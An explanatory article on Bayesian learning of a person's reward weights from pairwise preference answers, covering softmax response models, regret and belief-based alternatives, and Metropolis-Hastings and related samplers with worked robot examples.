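# Sampling-Based Bayesian Beliefs About a Person's Reward Parameters, Learned from Preference Answers

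## Learning what a person values from their choices

Preference-based reward learning methods estimate what a person wants from their choices between behaviours. The machine shows two ways of doing a task, the person picks one, and the machine revises its estimate and asks about another pair. Much of the work comes from robotics, where other ways of telling a machine what to do have problems. A person could demonstrate the task, but steering a robot arm with many joints is hard even for experts, and people do not always want a machine to act as they would. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A person could also score each behaviour, but few people can do that reliably. Choosing between two behaviours is easier, but each choice gives at most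 one bit of information, so a handful of answers leaves much about the person's preferences uncertain.

In the Bayesian version of the method, the machine represents its uncertainty about what the person values as a probability distribution, called its belief. Each answer shifts probability towards the possibilities that fit that answer.

### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the complete sequence of states the robot passes through and the actions it takes in them. People rarely have preferences about such a long list of positions and motor commands, but they do care about coarser things, such as how fast the robot went and whether it came too near them. So a designer picks a few measurable properties, called features, and describes each state s by a short vector φ(s) of their values. Adding these vectors up along the trajectory gives its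 feature totals, Φ(ξ). *CRED* (2026), which also designs the environments in which the person compares behaviours, discounts later steps so that they count for less in the sum. Φ can also be any other function of the whole trajectory, such as its top speed.

The reward of a trajectory is a single number for how good it is by this person's lights. The standard assumption is that reward is linear in the features:

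R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dΦ_d(ξ)

The vector w holds one weight for each of the d features. A large positive weight means the person wants more of that feature, a weight of zero means they don't care about it, and a negative weight means they want less of it.

For example, a household robot might carry things from room to room while people are around. The designer describes its behavior with two features, speed and clearance (the distance it keeps from people), and rescales both to run from 0 to 1. The reward is w₁ times speed plus w₂ times clearance, so the model represents what a person values with just two numbers, w₁ and w₂.

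The designer has fixed the features and the robot can compute them for any trajectory, so learning what the person wants comes down to learning w, the only unknown in the formula. This is a big simplification that researchers make for convenience, not a finding about people. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a paper on a software library for these methods, describes linearity as a common assumption that keeps the Bayesian calculation tractable. If someone mainly hates the whine of the robot's motor, no w is correct in a model that contains only speed and clearance.

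### Why choices leave the length of w open

Suppose for the moment that the person never errs. They then pick trajectory A over trajectory B exactly when R(A) is greater than R(B), which is to say when

w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

Only the sign of the left-hand side matters. Multiplying w by ten also multiplies the left-hand side by ten, but its sign stays the same for every possible pair, so the person makes the same choices. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, state more generally that w and cw lead to the same true preferences for any positive constant c. Error-free choices can therefore reveal the direction of w, which is the rate at which the person would trade speed for clearance, but not how strongly the person feels about speed and clearance overall.

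Without some limit on w, a belief about it would have to spread over infinitely many vectors that represent the same preferences. The usual remedy is to restrict the length of w to at most 1 (‖w‖ ≤ 1), which confines it to a ball of radius 1, or a disc when there are two features. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) adopted this limit, and *CRED* still uses it, citing uniqueness as the reason.

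The limit caps the length of w but does not fix it. The vectors (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.3) both lie inside the disc, and error-free choices cannot distinguish them. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) sets the length to exactly 1, which removes the ambiguity. The looser limit is still useful because real people make errors, and in the usual model of their answers, a longer w represents a person who answers more consistently.

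### Five candidates for one person

A real belief covers a continuous range of weights, but five candidates are enough for working through an example by hand. Each candidate w is an arrow of length 1, with speed on the horizontal axis and clearance on the vertical axis. An arrow at 0 degrees represents a person who cares only about speed, and one at 90 degrees represents a person who cares only about clearance. The other three arrows are at 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees. Before asking any questions, the robot assigns each candidate a probability of 0.2.

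Suppose we ask the person to choose between two robot trajectories, the dash and the detour. In the dash, the robot crosses the room at full speed and brushes past anyone standing there, so its feature totals for speed and clearance are (1, 0). In the detour, it moves slowly around the edge of the room, and its totals are (0, 1). The reward of the dash is therefore the weight on speed, and the reward of the detour is the weight on clearance.

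| Angle of w | Weight on speed | Weight on clearance | What the person values | Their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | only speed | dash |
| 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.38 | mostly speed | dash |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | both equally | a tie |
| 67.5° | 0.38 | 0.92 | mostly clearance | detour |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | only clearance | detour |

The five arrows skip every direction in between. They also exclude negative weights, so the robot rules out in advance a person who would like it to go slowly for its own sake. A uniform prior over the whole disc, the kind *CRED* uses in all its experiments, would include those possibilities.

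### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how an answer should change the belief. Write Q for the question and q for the answer the person gives:

p(w | q, Q) = P(q | Q, w) × p(w) / P(q | Q)

The term p(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the answer. P(q | Q, w) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with weights w would answer this question in this way. It comes from an assumed model of how people answer, the response model. On the left stands the posterior, the probability of w once the answer is in. The denominator, P(q | Q), is the probability of the answer averaged over every candidate w. Its only job is to make the posterior add up to 1, and most papers drop it and write that the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

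p(w | q, Q) ∝ P(q | Q, w) × p(w)

Suppose the person picks the detour. If they never err and toss a coin when the two options tie, the likelihood of that answer is 0 for the arrows at 0 and 22.5 degrees, 0.5 for the arrow at 45 degrees, and 1 for the other two. Multiplying each likelihood by the prior of 0.2 gives 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing these by their sum, 0.5, gives a posterior of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

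One answer permanently ruled out two candidates only because we assumed that people never err. A more realistic response model gives each answer a nonzero probability under every w, so an answer can make a candidate unlikely without eliminating it, and a later answer can make it more likely again.

For the next question the robot applies the same rule again, with the posterior from the first answer as the new prior. After n answers the belief is proportional to the original prior multiplied by n likelihoods, one per answer:

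p(w | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ p(w) × P(q₁ | Q₁, w) × … × P(qₙ | Qₙ, w)

This product is valid only if each answer depends on nothing but the current question and w. Bıyık and colleagues state this assumption. It fails if the person gets tired or warms to the robot during the session.

With five candidates, the denominator is a sum of five terms. When w can be any point in a ball of several dimensions, the denominator is an integral, which rarely has a usable formula. Practitioners therefore store the belief as a set of samples, which are candidate values of w that lie more densely where the posterior is higher. The five arrows are a simplified version of such a set.

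Keeping a belief over many possible answers takes more work than keeping a single best guess, but it is useful mainly because the evidence seldom picks out one answer. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a four-state example in which a reward concentrated at any one of three states would explain the same expert behaviour. Similarly, after the detour, the arrows at 67.5 and 90 degrees are tied, even though a person at 90 degrees would not mind how long the robot took to bring the tea and a person at 67.5 degrees would eventually complain.

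A single guess can be right by luck. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* describes a learner that has received one error-free answer. The answer rules out half of all possible directions, and the average of the remaining half points along the question's feature difference. If this difference happens to line up with the person's true weights, the average direction is exactly right, even though half of all directions are still possible. Someone who saw only the guess could not tell this from real knowledge. The spread of the belief shows how much is still uncertain, and the machine can also use it to choose the next question.

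### Where the method came from

The first Bayesian methods learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour, and its early algorithms returned a single reward function. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir instead put a prior over reward functions, treated an expert's actions as evidence, drew samples from the posterior and used their mean as the estimate. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were substantially closer to the true reward than those of an established algorithm by Ng and Russell. In 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, replaced demonstrations with comparisons. The expert, which was a computer program in the experiments, saw two short runs from the same starting state and indicated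 which was more like the target behaviour. Wilson and colleagues inferred the parameters of the expert's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, rather than reward weights. Their posterior also had no simple closed form, and they approximated it with samples, but they acted on the most probable sample instead of the mean.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) combined a distribution over reward functions, comparisons as evidence, and questions generated by the system. They tested the method on simulated driving and then with real people. Later work at Stanford kept the same core. Bıyık and Sadigh, for instance, represented the belief by 1,000 samples and evaluated their method by how closely the direction of the belief's mean matched that of the true weights. In 2021, Bıyık and colleagues released APReL, a Python library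 that splits the method into interchangeable modules for the response model, the belief and the choice of questions. The library's belief module uses sampling, which they describe as already in wide use.

APReL's *Example*, in the library's documentation, shows a complete run. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on the hillside, which it can do only by backing up first to gain speed. The features are the car's lowest position, its highest position and its average speed. After ten answers from a person, the mean of the belief was about (−0.28, 0.73, 0.62), and a separate learning program trained on this reward drove the car to the flag. Ten answers is very little data for that result, even on a toy problem with three features. The first weight came out negative because backing up goes together with getting far, presumably not because anyone wants the car to roll backwards for its own sake.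 The trained car backed up as far as it could.

The set-up has changed little since. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still approximates the posterior over w with a set of samples, and *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* gives each sample its own weight. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) departs further, replacing the short vector w with the many parameters of a neural network. Its algorithm first trains the network briefly on some initial answers and records how the parameters move. It then keeps a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief over the few directions in which they moved most and updates that belief by formula after each answer, so it doesn't need to store samples.

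## How the person's answers are modelled

The response model has to allow for mistakes, or a single wrong answer could permanently rule out the true weights. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) chose their model in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* because they expect the user to make occasional errors. Most work on this method uses the same formula.

### The softmax model

Suppose a question Q offers K trajectories. The softmax model says that a person with weights w picks trajectory ξₖ with probability

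P(ξₖ | Q, w) = exp(β R(ξₖ)) / [exp(β R(ξ₁)) + … + exp(β R(ξ_K))]

Each trajectory gets a score that grows exponentially with its reward, and its probability is its share of the total score. The number β, which is zero or positive, is the rationality coefficient. With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

P(A | Q, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ΔΦ)), where ΔΦ = Φ(A) − Φ(B)

This is the S-shaped logistic curve. It equals one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward grows relative to the other option's. The two-option form is called the Bradley-Terry model. Economists and psychologists call the general form the Luce-Shepard choice rule (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*).

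One way to derive the curve is to assume that people perceive the quality of each option with random error and pick whichever looks better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that if the error in the perceived difference follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, the probability of picking A is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. For an error of scale s, the same calculation gives β = 1/s, so a person whose perception is twice as noisy has half the β.

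In this model, the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on the other options. This causes a problem when there are three or more options and some are nearly identical. If someone is indifferent between the dash and the detour, and a second dash almost identical to the first is added, the model gives each option a probability of one third. The probability that the person picks either dash is then two thirds, up from a half with only one dash, even though their preferences haven't changed. Most experiments avoid this problem by showing only two trajectories at a time.

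### What β does

This example uses the same five candidate arrows with a longer errand. Option A dashes through two rooms in a row, with feature totals of (2, 0). Option B detours around both, with totals of (0, 2). The difference ΔΦ is therefore (2, −2), and the probability of choosing A is as follows.

| Angle of w | w·ΔΦ | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (only speed) | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
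| 22.5° | 1.08 | 0.5 | 0.747 | 0.996 |
| 45° (both equally) | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 67.5° | −1.08 | 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.004 |
| 90° (only clearance) | −2.00 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.000 |

At β = 0, everyone is equally likely to pick either option, so the answer carries no information about w. At β = 1, a person who cares only about speed still picks the slow option about one time in eight. As β grows, the model approaches a person who never errs, although someone who values both options equally is still equally likely to pick either one at any β.

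In this model, people often make mistakes when two options are nearly equal in reward, and seldom when one is far better. That seems right for at least some questions. *Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Nobody could tell the two speeds apart, and the model predicts that the answer will be close to random.

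The value of β means little by itself because β and w enter the formula only as a product. Doubling β and halving w leaves every probability unchanged, which is why Knox and colleagues mostly leave β out. For the same reason, a longer w can represent a more consistent person. With β fixed at 1, halving the length of an arrow at 0 degrees lowers the probability of option A from 0.881 to 0.731.

The scale of the features matters in the same way. In the earlier one-room question, where ΔΦ was (1, −1), a person who cares only about clearance would pick the dash 27% of the time at β = 1, compared with 12% in the two-room version. Measuring clearance in different units would change both figures. Bıyık and colleagues rescale the features to have unit variance when the robot acts at random. This makes β comparable across tasks, but a given β may still be wrong for a particular person.

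### The 2017 rule

Sadigh and colleagues used a different likelihood in 2017, and later papers kept it alongside the softmax. Write I = +1 if the person picks A and I = −1 if they pick B. The softmax probability of the answer, with β = 1, is 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·ΔΦ)). The 2017 rule replaces it with

min(1, exp(I w·ΔΦ))

If the chosen option has the higher reward under a candidate, that candidate keeps its full weight. Otherwise, its weight shrinks exponentially with the gap in reward between the two options. Bıyık and Sadigh present this rule as an approximation to the softmax that speeds up sampling, and Biyik and colleagues still used it for that purpose in 2024.

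The 2017 rule's values for the two possible answers add up to 1 + exp(−|w·ΔΦ|), which is more than 1, so they are not probabilities. For the candidate at 0 degrees, the values are 1 and 0.135. For the candidate at 45 degrees, both values are 1, so they add up to 2. Dividing either value by the sum gives exactly the softmax. The 2017 rule is therefore the softmax multiplied by this sum, which is close to 1 for candidates under which one option is much better than the other, and 2 for candidates under which the options are equally good.

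This factor varies with w, so Bayes' rule does not cancel it. Whatever the person answers, the 2017 rule favours candidates for which the two options tie. In the example, the candidate at 45 degrees starts with a probability of 0.2. Under the softmax it stays at 0.2 after either answer, which is correct because an indifferent person was equally likely to give either one. Under the 2017 rule it rises to 0.288 after either answer, so merely asking the question shifts the belief. The distortion from one question is modest, but it recurs with every question.

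### "About equal" as an answer

People who can't see a difference between two options may prefer to say so. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" button to questions with two trajectories, building on a model that Krishnan published in 1977. Their version has one new parameter, δ ≥ 0, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

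P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

δ acts as a handicap that each option has to overcome before the person will name it. The three probabilities add up to 1. When δ = 0, the third is zero and the other two are the ordinary softmax probabilities.

With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the person in the two-room question who cares only about speed now picks A with probability 0.731, B with 0.047, and "about equal" with 0.222. The person at 45 degrees says "about equal" with probability 0.462 and picks each trajectory with 0.269. Someone who is exactly indifferent therefore still names a winner more often than not, so δ isn't a hard threshold. An "about equal" answer is also evidence, because it makes weights that strongly favour either option less likely.

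In simulations on four tasks, the extra button reduced the number of wrong answers. When the robot chose its questions to gain as much information as possible, simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run if they had to choose, and 1.1 to 1.7 if they could say "about equal". They pressed the button six to nine times per run. A model of this same form generated the simulated users, so the result shows how useful the button is if the model is right, but is not evidence that real people use the button this way.

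### When w is not the only unknown

Both β and δ describe the person, so they may differ between users. One user may be decisive and careful, while another is distracted. In an appendix to *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues therefore collect everything unknown about how the person answers in a second vector, and the machine holds a joint belief over this vector and w. The "user parameters" are then w, β and δ, and each sample in the belief describes a hypothetical person's values and answering habits. With β included, βR replaces R in all the formulas above.

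In a test of the idea for δ alone, each of 100 simulated users had a δ drawn at random between 0 and 2, and the robot assumed only that δ was not negative. The robot learned faster when it was given δ, but even without δ it did better with the "about equal" button than without the button.

β and the length of w again affect the predicted answers only through their product, so if both are free, no number of answers can separate them. A designer who wants to learn β from the answers should fix the length of w at exactly 1. Many experiments set β to a constant and treat w as the only unknown.

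### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

However the parameters are set, the softmax assumes that people judge a trajectory only by the reward summed along it. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return, because people often see a short clip from a longer task. They describe two clips of a car travelling fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet. The softmax therefore predicts that people will prefer it, although most would presumably choose the second.

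Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best behaviour possible. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that anyone could collect from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

regret(ξ) = V(start) − [R(ξ) + V(end)]

and the probability of choosing A is the same logistic curve as before, with regret(B) − regret(A) in place of R(A) − R(B). Perfect behaviour has zero regret. The clip that ends just short of the wall has a large regret, because V(end) is terrible.

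*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates the difference with a grid world in which every move has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two moves toward the goal, and the other shows two wasted moves. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the softmax gives each a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. The regret of the wasted moves is 4, because the agent has lost two points and will lose two more getting back. With β = 1, the regret model gives the better clip a probability of 0.98.

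When results depend on chance, regret measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck. For example, someone who judges by summed reward approves of buying a lottery ticket that happened to win, while someone who judges by regret still disapproves of the purchase.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by showing Amazon Mechanical Turk workers clips from a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep cost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards it learned led to better behaviour in the game. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains agents on a reward learned from people's judgements) cites earlier evidence that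 a third model, based on the change in expected return over the clip, also fitted human choices better than summed reward. It proposes training people, and designing the interface, so that they answer as the chosen model assumes.

There is also a theoretical argument against assuming that people judge clips by summed reward. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the total for all clips of the same length by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. But the best behaviour can change. In the grid world, changing the reward per move from −1 to +1 makes it best never to reach the goal. If a person judged by summed reward, a learner could not distinguish these two rewards even with unlimited answers. Knox and colleagues prove that it could if the answers were based on regret.

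Another of their examples shows that human error can be useful. A safe action earns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to win some number of points or lose 10. A person who judges by summed reward and never errs will always rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 points or 11. These answers therefore can't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking, which depends on whether the win exceeds 10. If the person sometimes errs, with the probabilities given by the softmax, the frequency of the errors reveals the size of the differences in reward. If the person judges by regret, the answers reveal whether the gamble is worth taking even without errors.

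How much this matters for robots depends on what people are shown. The two models give the same predictions when results are predictable, both trajectories start in the same state, and both run to the end of the task. Two complete trips across a room from the same doorway meet these conditions, and Biyik and colleagues already assume a shared starting state within each question. The predictions differ seriously for clips that stop midway, such as a few seconds of driving. The regret model takes much more computation. Because V depends on w, the machine has to work out the best possible behaviour for each candidate w before it can score an answer, while the softmax needs only a dot product. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, which Knox and colleagues concede is less true of people with little expertise in the task.

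### What the person thinks the robot can do

The best possible behaviour may be the wrong standard if the robot is clumsy. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but someone who doubts the car's abilities will prefer the long one, even if the clip shows the car driving the cliff road without a mistake.

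The belief-based model has the same form as the regret model, but replaces V with the reward that the person expects this particular robot to collect from each state onwards. The two models coincide if the person thinks the robot is perfect. Suppose a clip ends with the household robot moving at full speed in front of a crowded doorway. A person might reject the clip because they don't trust the robot to stop, even if they want no more clearance than anyone else. The softmax model would treat that answer as evidence of a higher weight on clearance.

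In a driving simulator study, researchers changed what people believed about the car before asking for their preferences. One group watched a video of it driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The group that saw the crash favoured the cautious clips more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

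The crash may also have made people more anxious about road safety in general, which would be a change in their values rather than their beliefs about the car. When the researchers asked what skills the car still needed, the group that saw the crash gave less favourable replies, so beliefs about the car did shift. It is harder to say whether that shift caused the change in preferences.

An agent does not always do best when the person has accurate beliefs about how often it makes errors. In a simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that acted at random half the time had an average return of −7.36 when the simulated person expected this and −8.45 when they expected no errors. But when the agent acted at random only a tenth of the time, its average return was 1.47 with a person who expected this and 3.11 with one who expected no errors.

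### Steady values and full attention

The driving study is also relevant to the assumption that answers are independent given w. If one video of the robot can shift later answers, so can the two videos shown in each earlier question. Dandekar and colleagues also point to research on anchoring, framing and order effects, and to work by Lichtenstein and Slovic on preferences that people form only when asked about them. A person whose preferences form this way has no fixed w for the first answers to reveal.

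Some patterns of answers don't fit any w. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning for language models, describes people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute dominates each comparison. With a fixed w, the three reward differences around such a loop must add to zero, so they can't all be positive. The softmax model can treat an occasional loop as an error. But if someone gives the same looping answers every time, the model can only represent them as very inconsistent, even though their answers are perfectly predictable.

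A similar problem arises if several people's answers are treated as one person's, as might happen when a family shares a robot. The review cites a proof that choices between two options can't identify the different types of people in such a mixture, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more options.

The softmax assumes that the person weighs every feature in every question, but someone watching a robot pass close to a child may not notice how fast it is going. If the person at 45 degrees, who values speed and clearance equally, overlooks speed in the two-room question, they choose A with probability 0.196 instead of 0.5 at β = 1. This makes them look like someone who cares mostly about clearance. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reports that differences in attention can make the Bradley-Terry estimate wrong even with unlimited data. *Asking Smarter Questions* allows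 for inattention by giving each feature its own β in each question, with 0 for a feature that the person ignores.

The model can also leave out something the person cares about. Katz and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers to compare simulated drives, each described by four hand-written features: lane position, speed, heading and distance from another car. They then trained a neural network to learn a fifth feature from each driver's answers. The extra feature improved predictions on new questions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. Some of what the four-feature model treated as error was therefore a consistent preference that its features could not express.

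## Representing the belief by samples

With only two weights, a computer could store the belief on a grid by evaluating the prior times the likelihood at 100 values of each weight, 10,000 points in all, and dividing by the total. With six weights, the same grid would need a trillion points. The softmax model doesn't lead to a convenient formula that would avoid the grid. A Gaussian prior stays Gaussian after a measurement with Gaussian error, so an update only changes its centre and spread, but the logistic curve has no prior that is equally simple to update. After n answers, the posterior is a product of n S-shaped curves, each rising in its own direction and all cut off at the edge of the ball. The integral of that product has no general closed form.

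Samples replace the integral with an average. Given M values of w drawn from the posterior, the expected value of any function g of the weights is approximately

E[g(w)] ≈ (1/M) × [g(w⁽¹⁾) + … + g(w⁽ᴹ⁾)]

The Monte Carlo approximation estimates the expected value of a function g(w) by averaging it over the samples. If g(w) is w, the average estimates the posterior mean. If g is 1 when the weight on clearance exceeds the weight on speed and 0 otherwise, the average is the fraction of samples in which clearance has the larger weight, which estimates the probability that the person cares more about clearance. If g is the softmax probability of answer A, the average is the predicted probability that the person will pick A.

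### Metropolis-Hastings

The difficulty is drawing from a distribution whose normalising constant nobody can compute. The standard solution came from physics. SAS's *Introduction to Bayesian Analysis Procedures*, a guide to statistical software, traces it to work by Metropolis and others in 1949 and 1953, and to Hastings in 1970. The algorithm builds a chain, a sequence of candidate weights in which each depends on the one before:

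1. Start at any w that the prior allows.
2. Propose a nearby candidate w′, usually by adding a small Gaussian random number to each weight.
3. Compute the ratio r = [p(w′) × P(answers | w′)] / [p(w) × P(answers | w)].
4. If r is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise, move with probability r and stay at w with probability 1 − r.
5. Record the current position, even if it has not changed, and go back to step 2.

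The denominator in Bayes' rule, P(answers), is the same at w and w′, so it cancels in the ratio and the algorithm never has to compute it. If a proposal lands outside the ball, its prior is zero, so r is zero and the chain stays where it is.

For example, suppose the person has answered the two-room question with B, the detour, and β is 1. The chain moves among the five arrows, proposing the neighbour on either side with equal probability and staying put if there is no arrow on that side. The likelihood of B is 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0.747 at 67.5 degrees. The priors are equal, so a move from 45 to 67.5 degrees has r = 0.747/0.5 = 1.49, and the chain always accepts it. The reverse move has r = 0.5/0.747 = 0.67, so the chain accepts it two times out of three.

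These acceptance rates make the chain spend the right share of its time at each arrow. With only five candidates, we can compute the posterior directly: 0.048, 0.101, 0.200, 0.299 and 0.352, from 0 to 90 degrees. A chain that spends these shares of its time at the arrows moves from 45 up to 67.5 degrees on 0.200 × ½ × 1 = 0.10 of all steps, and back down on 0.299 × ½ × 0.67 = 0.10 of them. The two flows are equal, so the shares stay the same. The repeats in step 5 are needed because recording only successful moves would undercount the most probable arrows, where the chain stays longest.

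The argument requires symmetric proposals, meaning that a proposal from w to w′ is as likely as one from w′ to w. Hastings extended the method to asymmetric proposals by multiplying r by the ratio of the probability of proposing w from w′ to the probability of proposing w′ from w.

### Step size, burn-in and thinning

If the steps are tiny, the chain accepts nearly all of them but moves very slowly. If they are huge, most proposals land on very improbable weights, so the chain rarely moves. A chain of small steps is a random walk, and the distance it covers grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so crossing a region 50 steps wide takes about 2,500 steps. Software usually tunes the step size based on the acceptance rate. The procedure described in SAS's *The MCMC Procedure* runs 500 iterations at a time, checks the acceptance rate against a target range, and by default repeats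 this up to 24 times. A common rule of thumb is to aim for a rate between a quarter and a half.

The chain's starting point is arbitrary, so users discard the first stretch, called the burn-in. They may also keep only every k-th step of the rest, which is called thinning. In MathWorks' *mhsample*, for example, the settings BurnIn=100 and Thin=4 drop the first 100 draws and then keep every fourth. Thinning makes the remaining samples less alike, but it discards information, and an average over the full chain is usually at least as accurate. Its main benefit is that later calculations, such as scoring thousands of possible questions, take less computation with fewer samples.

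A single step size works badly when the belief is long and thin. Suppose the answers have established how the person trades speed for clearance, which sets the direction of w, but not how consistently they answer, which sets its length. If the belief has a spread of 0.5 along that direction and 0.02 across it, a sampler taking steps of 0.02 needs about 625 tries to drift from one end to the other.

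Adaptive Metropolis fixes this by learning the shape of the belief from the chain's history. It computes the covariance matrix C of the positions so far, which measures how far the chain has ranged in each direction, and draws the next step from a Gaussian with covariance (2.4²/d) × C, where d is the number of weights. Adding a little noise in every direction keeps the proposals from collapsing onto a line. Katz and colleagues use this algorithm to draw a new set of samples after each answer. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) also uses it, on the grounds that the belief can have any shape. The theoretical drawback is that the proposals depend on the chain's whole past, so the balance argument above no longer applies directly, and convergence requires the adaptation to fade over time. A cautious user adapts the proposal only during burn-in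 and then keeps it fixed.

Several recent papers instead use the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which follows the slope of the log posterior to reach distant weights that are still probable. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reran NUTS from scratch in every round of learning. It used 100 warm-up steps, then 200 to 1,000 more depending on the environment, and kept every second sample.

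### When the belief has one peak

In the standard set-up, the belief is log-concave, so it can't have two separate peaks. A function is log-concave if the graph of its logarithm never falls below the straight line between any two points on that graph. Two separate peaks would have a dip between them, where the logarithm would fall below this line.

The logarithm of the softmax probability is concave in w when β is fixed. Multiplying the likelihoods of several answers adds their logarithms, and a sum of concave functions is concave. The uniform prior on the ball adds a constant inside and minus infinity outside, which preserves concavity because the ball is convex. The posterior is therefore log-concave, with a single peak or plateau, whatever the person answers. The same holds for the 2017 rule of Sadigh and colleagues, who describe their distribution over weights as log-concave. It also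 holds for the "about equal" answer when δ is fixed, since its probability is a constant times the product of two logistic functions. A chain can start anywhere in the ball and reach every probable region without having to cross an improbable region between two peaks.

Fixing the length of w at exactly 1 removes this guarantee, because the surface of a sphere isn't convex. A straight line between two of its points leaves the surface. For example, a person might answer ten questions in which the options differ only in speed, with ΔΦ = (2, 0), and pick the faster option five times and the slower one five times. With β = 1, the most probable weights are those with no weight on speed. In the disc, these weights form a line through the centre, but the circle contains only two of them, one for a person who wants as much clearance as possible and one for a person who wants as little as possible.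 A chain that moves around the circle from one to the other in small steps has to pass through weights whose likelihood is 1.3% of that at the peaks, so it may take a very long time to cross.

An unknown β also removes the guarantee, but often does less harm. The likelihood is log-concave in the product βw, but not in β and w as two separate variables. If w has length 1, though, β and w are the length and direction of the vector βw. Under flat priors, a chain can move from one direction to its opposite by passing through β = 0, so treating β as unknown in the example reconnects the two peaks. A prior that makes small values of β improbable blocks that path.

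In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how a user weighs different qualities of generated text. They require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so no two possible values of w point in opposite directions. This also fixes the scale of w, so they can sample the weights together with a noise temperature, which corresponds to 1/β.

The belief is harder to sample when the answers come from a mixture of people. If each answer could have come from either of two users, its likelihood is an average of two logistic curves, and an average of log-concave functions need not be log-concave. Swapping the two users' labels also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so every peak has a matching peak with the users' weights swapped. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) handles demonstrations from several experts without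 fixing the number of distinct sets of weights in advance. It uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed.

### How accurate the averages are

Suppose one weight has a posterior spread (standard deviation) of 0.3. The average of M independent samples typically misses the exact posterior mean by 0.3/√M, which is 0.03 for 100 samples. Successive steps of a chain resemble each other, though, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent draws. The effective sample size is

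M / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …)

where ρₖ is the correlation between positions k steps apart. If the correlation is 0.6 between neighbours, 0.36 at two steps, and so on, the denominator is 4. The 100 samples are then worth 25, and the typical error doubles to 0.06.

Even 0.06 is small next to the weight's own uncertainty of 0.3, so a few hundred decent samples are usually enough to estimate a mean. Rare outcomes require more. If 1% of the belief lies on weights under which a behaviour would be terrible, 100 independent samples will contain one such weight on average, but more than a third of the time they will contain none. Running the chain for longer reduces only this sampling error, and doesn't narrow the belief or correct a wrong response model.

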